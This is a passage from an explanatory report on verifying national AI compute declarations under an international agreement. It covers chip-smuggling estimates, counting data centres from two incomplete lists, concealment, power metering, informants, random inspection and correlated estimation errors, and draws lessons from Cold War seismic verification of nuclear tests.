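- Diversion, which covers chips leaving legal supply chains. Court cases and news investigations describe almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounts these allegations for errors and then scales them up for cases that nobody has detected. The result is about 530,000.
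- Resale, which covers chips on sale inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. The result is about 700,000.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. An 80% rate would mean one undetected chip for every four detected, while a 10% rate would mean nine undetected chips for every one detected. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow it to choose confidently between these rates.

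Averaging the two results gives a narrower interval than either alone, but the narrower interval is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Both rely on investigative journalism, so smuggling that reporters never hear about could make both too low.

Chip accounts can also reveal a discrepancy that satellite images of the buildings could not. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

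### Two incomplete lists

If two people search for data centres independently, the overlap between their lists indicates how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The simplest estimate is

total = sites on list A × sites on list B / sites on both

Suppose list A has 60 sites, list B has 50, and 40 appear on both. List A includes 40 of the 50 sites on list B, or 80%. If list A also includes 80% of all sites, there are 60/0.8 = 75 in total. Together the lists contain 70 different sites, so about five are on neither.

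Suppose the country has another 20 sites that neither searcher could have found. The lists and their overlap do not change, so the estimate is still 75, although the true number is 95. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of about ±6, which is too narrow to include the true number.

The estimate can be far too low even if nobody is hiding anything, because the same sites tend to be easy for everyone to find. Suppose 50 of a country's 100 sites are well known and 50 are obscure, and each searcher finds 90% of the well-known sites and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list would have 55 sites, and 42 or 43 would appear on both. The formula would give a total of 71 instead of 100. Two inventories that started from news reports would underestimate the total for the same reason.

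Missed matches between the lists push the estimate up instead. If four of the 40 shared sites appeared under different names and nobody noticed, the counted overlap would drop to 36 and the estimated total would rise to 83.

A random sample of buildings would make a better second list than another inventory, because a site's fame would not affect whether it was sampled. If reviewers found 50 data centres in the sample and 40 were already in the inventory, they could estimate that the inventory covered 80% of the sites they could recognise. The verifier would have to weight the results if some buildings were more likely to be selected than others.

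The two sets of smuggling evidence are unsuitable for this calculation because nobody knows how many chips appear in both. For example, Epoch AI notes that servers on sale in China in mid-2025 may or may not have been the ones American prosecutors later described.

### Whether a large site can be hidden

When Epoch AI launched its inventory, it argued that large data centres are hard to hide because they need massive chillers to keep their equipment from overheating. The sites it has found support this for companies that build openly, but provide little evidence about whether a government with a reason to hide its chillers could do so. Even Amazon's standard buildings, which are not hidden, have no obvious fans.

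Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which needs about 6 megawatts, if it already had the chips. They expect that twenty such clusters could eventually train one model together, as a single 100,000-chip site would. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to break an agreement could afford it.

This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. They add that fewer than 20 fabrication plants make AI chips, and that an agreement would regulate those chips rather than data centres in general. In 2024, more than 80% of data-centre power went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who visited every data centre would have spent most of their time on irrelevant ones. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, because tracking new chips does not locate those a state acquired earlier.

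Koopmanschap and Barten similarly do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider sites at the upper end difficult to hide. Electricity use would not show whether a site is a data centre, because a constant load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital campus.

Ordinary industry hides a data centre better when there are many similar loads. Parshall calculates that a single site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts to perform 10²⁷ operations in two years, and assumes that a factory sharing its electricity meter would have to use at least five times as much power to hide it. Only about fifty American industrial sites are that large. Fewer than a thousand are large enough to hide a site with 2,048 chips, which uses 3.3 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could therefore blend in with other large loads,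 but inspectors could visit every candidate in the United States.

The assumed factor of five does not hold for a plant that has stopped production to free up power for chips. The proposal to inspect every aluminium smelter addresses that case.

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining shows how much capacity can stay hidden when it is spread over many sites. Parshall cites Cambridge data that put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at almost zero in August 2021, after the authorities had begun closing mines, and at 22.3% in September. Cambridge took this as a sign of significant underground mining. The Chinese government had access to the country's electricity records, which a foreign verifier might not. Mining machines are cheaper and easier to spread out than AI chips, so the comparison probably overstates how easily AI clusters could escape notice.

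### What power data adds

Electricity records can reveal a data centre inside a building that looks ordinary from above. Parshall tested this for clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

A cluster with its own meter stands out because it runs day and night. If it trains AI models continuously, its load factor (average power divided by peak power) stays close to 1. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses much less electricity at night. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Inspectors could visit all the buildings with load factors that high.

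A cluster that shares a larger customer's meter is much harder to identify. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster. The verifier can't tell from power data which of these sites has one, but can use the data to list sites for random inspection.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from BC Hydro, equal to 1.6% of the utility's sales. BC Hydro reports that its smart-meter programme cut the theft by more than 80%. It later compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded. That comparison detects only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a data centre whose host paid the full bill.

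Parshall's results apply to a government monitoring its own grid with meters it trusts, and they do not cover sites that generate their own power. Under an international agreement, the government under suspicion might control both the utility and the records. A foreign verifier would need its own meters or data obtained through espionage, which Wasil and colleagues mention as a possibility.

### What informants add

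An informant can identify a site that gives no visible or electrical sign of its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. It describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple to set up, but says it is unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

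The number of people makes a large difference. If each of n insiders independently has a probability p of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each insider has a 1% probability of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 insiders and over 99% with 500. A government could lower this probability by choosing loyal staff and threatening them, and people who work together do not decide independently. Smaller sites need fewer staff, but splitting a project into many of them may not reduce the total number of insiders much. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

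American financial regulation offers a precedent for paying informants. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The company paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. The regulator could protect them under US law, but an international body could not easily protect someone inside a secret government programme. A state might also stop its staff from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

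Tips can reveal particular sites, but they can't be scaled up to a national total because nobody knows how likely each hidden site was to be reported. The verifier should therefore add each confirmed site to the total with a weight of one.

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If images missed 80% of hidden sites and informants missed 60%, and the misses were independent, 48% of hidden sites would be missed by both. An operator who prepared for both methods would make the misses less independent, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 60%.

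### The odds of finding a hidden site by random inspection

Inspectors can recognise a site whose exterior reveals nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and as the method with the strongest precedent in existing agreements, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Suppose 20 of 2,000 candidate buildings contain hidden sites, and inspectors visit 100 buildings chosen at random. Each hidden site has a 5% chance of being visited, so the chance that inspectors miss all 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. They therefore have a 64% chance of finding at least one if they recognise every hidden site they visit. If they recognise only half of them, the chance falls to 40%.

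| Hidden sites among 2,000 buildings | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one | The same, if inspectors recognise half | Inspections for a 95% chance, if they recognise all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | about 900 |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | about 280 |
| 100 | more than 99% | 92% | about 60 |

Random inspection is therefore much more likely to detect a violation spread over many sites than one at a single site. Parshall finds the same pattern for the 235,000 American sites that could hide a 16-chip cluster. Performing 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 131 clusters, and inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Performing 10²⁵ operations would take only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need to make about 24,100 visits a year. The American workplace-safety agency does about 30,000 inspections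 a year, so even 24,100 is conceivable in a country of that size.

These numbers double if inspectors recognise only half of the clusters they visit. Repeat visits help if inspectors missed a cluster by chance, but not if it is so well hidden that every inspector would overlook it.

Inspecting buildings at random also provides reference labels that do not depend on images, so the verifier can estimate the number of hidden sites as well as look for them. If 100 inspections found one hidden site, the estimate would be 20 hidden sites among the 2,000 buildings, with a 95% interval from one to more than 100. If the inspections found none, there could still be nearly 60.

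An inspection programme can deter violations without finding every site. In Parshall's model, a government will break the agreement if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

where the gain is what it expects from an undetected violation, and the penalty is what it would lose if caught. If the gain is four times the penalty, the chance of being caught has to reach 80% to deter it. With 20 hidden sites among the 2,000 buildings, that would take about 155 inspections instead of 100. If the government put all 20 sites in buildings that were not on the list of candidates, the chance would be zero however many inspections took place.

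## Combining the errors and testing a declared total

Suppose a government declares that its AI data centres have 10,000 megawatts of IT power, and a verifier estimates 12,000. Whether the gap is evidence of a false declaration depends on how large the errors in the site estimates are and whether they cancel in the total.

### Measured errors and judged errors

| Source of error | What its size rests on | What would reduce it |
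|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Measured: the sample itself gives the standard error | More checked buildings |
| Labels | Measurable, but apparently still unmeasured for data centres | Buildings whose use is known from another source |
| IT power per site | Partly measured, against reference values that are sometimes estimates too | Inspections, meter readings |
| H100e per megawatt | Mostly judgement about which chips a site uses | Chip records |
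| Coverage | Mostly judgement about chip sales, smuggling and concealment | Chip records, inspections, informants |

If the total is a number of buildings multiplied by their average power and by H100e per megawatt, the squares of the relative errors approximately add:

(error of total)² ≈ (sampling error)² + (power error)² + (conversion error)²

This assumes that the three errors are fairly small and independent. Suppose they are 3%, 19% and 20%. The combined standard error is then 28%, and it would still be 28% if the verifier checked every building in the country.

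The 20% in this example is a guess about chips. Changing it to 10% would narrow the 95% margin from ±54% to ±42% without any new evidence about the country. Readers who saw only the final interval could not tell that its width depended on a guess, and a government that disputed the result would not know which part to challenge.

Coverage does not belong in the formula because missing sites can only make the total too low, and a symmetrical margin would misrepresent their effect.

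### Fifty sites and one cooling model

Suppose the country has 50 known data centres of equal size. As with Epoch AI's estimates, there is an 80% chance that the estimated IT power of each is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, each site's power has a standard deviation of about 27%. The relative standard error of the total is then

27% × √( 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ )

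where n is the number of sites and ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two of them. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero. Overestimates at some sites mostly cancel underestimates at others, and the standard error of the total is about 4%. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 19%.

A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance comes from an error common to every site. Several of Epoch AI's inputs could cause such an error. Epoch AI applies the same cooling model to many sites, uses the same default values of peak PUE, and assumes that other computing equipment always adds 14% to the AI servers' power. If the cooling model's estimates are 15% too high for a type of chiller that a whole country uses, every site in that country will look 15% too large.

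Nobody appears to have measured this correlation. It may be low for American sites, because tuning the cooling model on reference data tends to remove the average error at sites like those in the data. The shared error could return in a country where companies buy different equipment or install more spare cooling.

Adding sites hardly reduces the standard error when the sites' errors are correlated. Going from 50 sites to 500 would reduce it from 4% to 1% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 19% if their correlation, ρ, were 0.5.

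Real sites also differ in capacity, so their errors cancel less completely. Colossus 2 and a few other very large sites have so much of the power in Epoch AI's inventory that the errors of its 99 sites would cancel only as well as those of roughly 38 equal sites. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the total would still be only about 4%. Correlation between the errors therefore matters much more than the exact number of sites.

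### The smallest excess a verifier could detect

A verifier can test a declared total by raising an alarm when the estimate exceeds it by more than 1.645 standard errors. An honest government then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of catching a false declaration, the true total has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the alarm level:

smallest detectable excess ≈ (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

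The table applies this to 50 equal sites and a declared total of 10,000 megawatts.

| Correlation between site errors | Standard error | Estimate that triggers an alarm (MW) | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 10,620 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 11,510 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 12,260 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 13,140 | 47% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 14,390 | 66% |

The same images and estimate of 12,000 megawatts would therefore trigger an alarm if the correlation were 0.1 but not if it were 0.25.

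These figures are slightly too low, because the formula keeps the error fixed in megawatts. If the error grows in proportion to the true total, the smallest detectable excess is about 10% for independent errors and 60% for errors with a correlation of 0.5.

The worst mistake would be to assume the errors are independent when they are correlated. The verifier would set the alarm threshold at 10,620 megawatts, but if the true correlation were 0.5, an honest government would have a 37% chance of triggering the alarm.

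The test would also miss 3,000 megawatts at hidden sites if the government had declared its 50 visible ones correctly.

Nuclear inspectors have used similar targets. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, in 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) numerical goals for the chance of detection, the chance of a false alarm, the time allowed and the quantity of material that matters. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

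The quantity goal is the hardest of these for a test of national totals to meet. If an agreement treated 10 megawatts of undeclared capacity as significant, even the 9% excess in the best case, about 940 megawatts, would be 94 times that threshold. The IAEA has faced a similar problem. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller concluded that the agency could not meet its detection goals at plants that process large amounts of plutonium.

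### Soviet nuclear tests and a shared error

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) explains that the analysts calibrated their formula at the Nevada test site, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site is colder and transmits the waves strongly, so without a correction the formula overestimated the size of every test there.

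The American government did apply a correction, and increased it several times as evidence accumulated. In 1987 the Reagan administration still reported that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that analysts had not properly accounted for the differences between the sites, which had led to overestimated yields and incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

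The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should have estimates slightly above it.

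Seismic estimates of the yield of Soviet tests were about as precise as today's estimates of data-centre power. Seismologists could usually estimate the yield to within a factor of 2 with 95% confidence, and most thought that newer methods could reduce this to about 1.5. Epoch AI's power estimates have an uncertainty factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence, which is equivalent to about 1.7 at 95%.

Random and shared errors also give a government different opportunities to cheat. A government can't predict whether a random error will make the estimate too high or too low, so the Office of Technology Assessment warns against treating the margin of error as a range in which cheating is safe. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a government that exceeded its declared total by 30% would still have a 47% chance of triggering an alarm.

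But a government could learn the direction of a shared error, because it knows its true capacity and can compare it with published estimates. If the estimates were consistently 20% too low, the government could leave a fifth of its capacity out of its declaration and still match them.

### Visits, meters and chip records

More images don't reduce a shared error, because the verifier applies the same conversion to each one. With ten pictures of a cooling tower, the verifier may be able to determine how many fans it has, but still can't tell from them that the model assumes too much cooling per fan.

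Bias from label errors also does not shrink as the sample grows. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a simulation in which 100 sample sites with 99% accurate labels gave a better estimate of map accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels. They advise improving the labelling once its bias is larger than the confidence interval.

Combining methods helps only if their errors are independent. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that three independent methods, each with a factor of uncertainty of 2, would have a combined factor of 1.5. Combining them would not reduce an error that all three shared. If some of the six sources on power at Abilene rely on the same assumptions, the six are weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be.

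Seismologists addressed this through calibration, measuring some explosions by an independent method and comparing the results with the seismic estimates. The two governments did this in 1988. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for a Soviet test. Their estimate was very close to the on-site measurements and supported earlier conclusions that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

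A verifier could calibrate the cooling model by visiting a few data centres. Inspectors could choose 10 of the 50 sites at random, establish their IT power exactly, and use the average difference from the estimates to correct the estimates for the other 40, as in prediction-powered inference. With a correlation of 0.5, this would cut the standard error of the total from 19% to about 5%, and the smallest detectable excess from 47% to 13%. Letting the government choose the 10 sites would undermine the correction, since it could pick sites where the model overestimated their power.

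Electricity meters could replace some visits, but they record the power a site draws, which understates its capacity when chips are idle, so the verifier would need readings taken at full load. Operators may also worry that the readings would expose secrets. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip, but that aggregated readings do not pose the same risk and still allow a good estimate of the computing done.

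Chip records would help most when the total is measured in H100e, because the verifier would no longer have to infer which chips each site uses. But records that omit smuggled chips would introduce a new shared error, so the verifier would still need to count the chips at some sites.

### Reporting visible and unseen capacity separately

A report on the 12,000-megawatt estimate could set out its results like this. The figures are invented. Both ranges for visible capacity are 95% ranges for the power of the 50 known sites.

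| Part of the total | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible capacity | 12,000 megawatts (8,300 to 17,400) | Labels are correct; site errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
| The same, with independent errors | 12,000 megawatts (11,100 to 12,900) | Labels are correct; sites share no error |
| Capacity implied by chips that nobody has located | 2,000 megawatts ± 5,300 | Chip records imply 14,000 megawatts, with a standard error of 10% |
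| Concealment scenario | 120 megawatts at twenty sites | None of the sites is recognisable from above |

Publishing both ranges for visible capacity shows how much they depend on the correlation, which readers may want to judge for themselves. If the verifier had sampled buildings to find the sites, each range would also have to include the sampling error.

The third line subtracts visible capacity from the capacity that chip records imply. Both numbers are large and uncertain, so the missing capacity could be anywhere from zero to more than 7,000 megawatts. Even after calibration at ten sites, the margin of error would be about ±3,000 megawatts, because most of the remaining error would come from the chip records.

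The hidden-site scenario should be reported separately because it would be too small to notice in the total. Twenty hidden sites of 6 megawatts each would add only 1% to the visible capacity, but together they might violate an agreement.

Epoch AI's 46% coverage figure is no substitute for these lines, because it applies to the whole world and not to a single country.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

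A government that receives an estimate from a rival, or from an outside research group, could check the following:

- Does the total refer to IT power, total power or H100e, on what date, and does it include finished buildings that are not yet running?
- Did the analysts draw a probability sample, and which buildings had no chance of selection?
- Did the reviewers label buildings without seeing the classifier's answer? Tyukavina and colleagues also advise keeping places with doubtful labels in the sample and testing how much they affect the result.
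- Are there standard errors for the total and for the accuracy figures, along with the formulas that produced them?
- What confidence level does each range use? For a test measured at 150 kilotons, a factor of 1.3 at 95% confidence, 1.5 at 80% and 2 at 50% all give nearly the same range, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.
- How many sites have power figures from inspections, meters or chip counts, and did the analysts tune their model on the same sites?
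- What correlation between site errors did they assume? If they don't mention one, they have probably assumed zero, and it is worth recalculating the range with 0.5.
- Do the chip records come from a source independent of the site estimates?
- Is unseen capacity separate from the main range?
- Did the analysts set the alarm level before they saw the result?

A good answer on sampling does not make up for a poor answer on power, because the largest error usually determines the width of the range.

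### What to do with an ambiguous result

The chance that an alarm at the 5% level is correct depends on how many declarations are false, and it can be well below 95%. Suppose one declaration in ten is false by enough for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Among 1,000 declarations, the test would correctly flag 80 false ones and wrongly flag 45 true ones, so 64% of the alarms would be correct. If only one declaration in 50 were false, the share would drop to 25%, which is why an alarm is a better reason to investigate a declaration than to accuse the government of lying.

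Investigators elsewhere already work this way. Parshall describes how Sacramento's electricity utility gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, for follow-up inspections. High consumption was a reason to inspect but not proof of a crime.

The two governments also agreed that one or two small, unintended breaches of the nuclear testing treaty a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, an estimate of 160 kilotons would be weak evidence of a violation. The estimate would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred.

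An AI agreement could specify a similar band above the declared total, in which the verifier may ask questions but not allege a violation. The parties should agree on its width in advance. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of 2 accurate enough to verify the testing treaty, but by the late 1980s the standard had become a factor of 1.3. Many people believed officials chose this figure because it matched the on-site system they were proposing at the time.

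How much certainty to require is a political choice. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, and argue that whether leaving the other 20% unmonitored is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose.

The best follow-up depends on which error could explain the result. If the doubt is about the cooling model, the verifier should ask to measure power at a few randomly chosen sites. If the doubt is about chips, purchase records and a count inside some buildings would be more useful. Neither approach would reveal an undeclared site. Parshall distinguishes between whether a declaration is complete and whether the declared chips are being used as stated. Visits to declared sites mainly help check how the chips are used.

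To address doubts about whether a declaration is complete, the verifier would need to inspect undeclared buildings or get information from people. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews by international authorities highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors would have intensive work at first, and would later be needed only for equipment changes, random checks and challenge inspections, which the verifier can demand when it suspects something.

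A government might refuse these requests to protect military or commercial secrets, so a refusal would not prove that it had cheated. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a detected violation, who should decide this and how to settle disputes. If an agreement also left these questions open, the verifier could do little with an ambiguous result except publish it.

The dispute over Soviet tests ended after the two governments negotiated better ways to measure them. Van der Vink and Paine report that the US Senate unanimously consented to ratify the testing treaty in September 1990, after negotiators completed extensive verification protocols.

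The Office of Technology Assessment suggested introducing limits in phases, starting with one that existing methods could monitor and lowering it as experience grew. The parties to an AI agreement could do the same with the margin above a declared total. In the example with 50 sites and a correlation of 0.5, the alarm threshold would start at 31% above the declared total and could fall to about 9% once inspectors had measured ten sites.
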